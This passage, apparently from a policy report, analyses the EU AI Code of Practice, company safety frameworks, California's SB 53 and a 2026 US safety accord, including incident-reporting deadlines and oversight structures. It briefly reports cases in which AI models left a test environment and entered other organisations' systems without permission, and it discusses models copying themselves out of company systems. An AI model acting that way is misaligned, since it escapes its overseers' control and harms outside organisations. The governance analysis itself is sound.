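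Developers also have to estimate when their models will reach the next tier. They can give a range of dates or a probability for each date, and may pool their forecasts with those of other developers. A taskforce of signatories worked on such forecasts in 2026. Good forecasts would give the AI Office time to prepare. But pooling them is difficult while companies' tiers differ, because "reach the next tier" could refer to 10% of testers at one company and 40% at another.

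### Evaluations and outside testers

The Code is more specific about evaluations than anything SC 42 has published, but it does not set a minimum number of prompts for a test or an acceptable score. The model report must include all results relevant to understanding the risks and at least five random examples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

If no independent evaluator tested the model before release, the developer must justify this. After release, it must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Access to that version is valuable because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and an outsider who can test only the public version may never find out. The developer chooses the evaluators using criteria it must publish, but it normally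 cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

None of this amounts to approval by a regulator. The model report is due by the day of release, and the AI Office can let a developer deliver it up to 15 business days later if the developer sends a shorter version first, so the AI Office will usually be checking a model people already use.

### Incident reports and responsibility

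The clearest limits in the chapter are the deadlines for reporting a serious incident. They start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| What the model helped cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems | 5 days |
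| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then has to send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether it met these deadlines, but what counts as "serious" is open to dispute. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A company could describe such a case as a serious breach or as a failed test that did little damage, and the five-day deadline applies only if it is described as a serious breach.

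The rules on responsibility require a developer to have someone manage the risks, someone else monitor that work, and others check and oversee it. A developer meets the requirement if, among other things, a board committee oversees the work and the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. It can choose a different structure if that suits the company. These rules make it less likely that the person who wants to launch a model is the only one who decides whether it is safe enough, though they do not make any particular model safer.

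In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist, because it was unclear what companies should do first.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were too small to train a model with systemic risk. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

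A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. The AI Office can demand documents from any developer whose model is on the EU market, test the model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted or withdrawn. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines, with the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk duties. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

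The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, not the Code, though it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount. To fine the second developer in the hacking example, it would need its own experts to show that a tier of 40% left a systemic risk the company should have reduced. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and make its hiring more like that of Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff far more than government usually does. They worried that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking where the technology was going.

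### Company frameworks and risk management standards

Safety frameworks existed before the Code. Anthropic published one in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more companies promised to write them. The Code drew on such frameworks and now also influences them. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with risk management standards such as ISO 31000 and ISO 14971. It finds that the frameworks contain elements missing from the standards, and vice versa.

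The frameworks name specific dangers of advanced AI, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds tied to decisions. Meta's framework, for example, linked its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold the model or release it. Some frameworks also provide for outside testing or reporting of serious incidents, which general risk management standards rarely mention.

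Companies often do not explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic, among the most open, said it had loosely modelled its levels on the American rules for handling dangerous germs. Companies define most thresholds by describing a capability in words, without estimating how likely it is to cause harm or how severe the harm would be. This makes it hard to tell whether a company's top level for cyberattacks represents as much risk as its top level for biological weapons, or whether two companies mean the same thing by "high".

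The standards require a company to answer these questions, and companies in other industries have tested the process for decades. But ISO 31000 doesn't specify which capabilities an AI developer should worry about or when it should stop.

Some industries do have numerical limits. Aviation allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If a single aircraft flew without a break, that would be one failure in

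1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours per year ≈ 114,155 years

Aircraft engineers can work with such a figure because they know how often parts fail and can combine the probabilities. AI developers have no comparable record of failures. An evaluation can show that 20% of testers broke into a simulated network, but estimating how many real hospitals would be attacked each year requires guessing how many people would try and how well the hospitals defend themselves. A precise limit would be of little use until those guesses improve.

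Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards make companies justify their thresholds and link them to likelihood and severity. This would help outsiders compare companies but would not set a limit either. Their analysis covers only what companies had published, and they acknowledge that some of the missing reasoning may exist in internal documents. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the subject. Marta Ziosi was a vice-chair of the Code, and James Gealy leads SC 42's preliminary study on AI safety. These roles may make them more hopeful about combining the two approaches, but their criticism of the frameworks is easy to check against the published texts.

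### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

The law does not name a standard or require developers to follow one. A company could probably meet this part of the law by explaining that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for its management system and an industry benchmark for its tests. But the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that does not follow its own framework, so a company that commits to a standard in its framework takes a legal risk if it then ignores that standard.

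If SC 42 publishes a good standard on testing language models, California would not have to change its law for the standard to matter, because developers would have to explain publicly what they do with it. The same rule also gives developers a reason to promise little, since a company that commits to a vague standard is less likely to break its promise than one that commits to a demanding standard.

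### The US accord and its missing standards

The federal government relies on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a two-page accord. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls
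- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The structure is close to the four roles in the EU's Code, so companies that follow the Code already have much of it. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, signed the accord.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says they agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027.

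The companies will apparently write these standards themselves. In the accord they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and the word "internal" suggests that each may end up with its own set. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contact with the task force will run through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include several of the signatories. The forum would therefore be an obvious place to agree on a common text. The published commitments give no role to ISO, IEC or any other standards body.

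Awkwardly, the auditors are due to start a month before the standards exist. The task force's work may also come too late to influence the standards, because the companies should already have decided what the minimum is by mid-February, when the task force's deadline falls. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. It has also commissioned a report on risks that include "model control and accountability".

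AI companies face no consequences for missing a date under the safety accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. He was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

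The accord could still be useful. An outside auditor may find problems that the company's own staff missed or did not want to report, and a board member who has read about them will find it harder to claim ignorance. The accord says its measures might eventually become law. If they do, legislators will probably start from whatever the companies have written by then.

### Faster rules with fewer authors

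The Code took nine months and the American companies have given themselves four months, both far less than EN 18286 took. These faster texts are also more relevant to the newest models. For example, the Code covers cases where a model copies itself out of a company's systems, and no published ISO or IEC standard sets a deadline for reporting such a case.

Far more people took part in drafting the Code than the 143 members Corporate Europe Observatory counted in JTC 21, but they could only comment, and depended on the chairs to listen. The Observatory also complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups did not. The chairs needed to know what the companies could do, but the workshops also gave the companies that the Code would bind an extra chance to argue for weaker duties. Participation in the US accord is much narrower, since its only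 parties are the government and the six companies.

Rules that can be written quickly are also easier to change, which can make them better or worse. The chairs wanted the Commission to review the safety chapter about every two years and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. An ISO committee could hardly revise a standard that often. A company can revise its own framework even faster. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it may relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Its reasoning has some force, since restraining one careful company does little good if a careless one has already released the same capability. But if every company reserved this right, the least careful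 one could lead the others to weaken their safeguards.

An international standard that contained a limit would prevent a company from relaxing its safeguards beyond that limit, because no company could change the standard alone. The Code offers less protection. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards for a model sold in Europe, it would have to send the AI Office the revised framework and be able to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. Under the US accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board.
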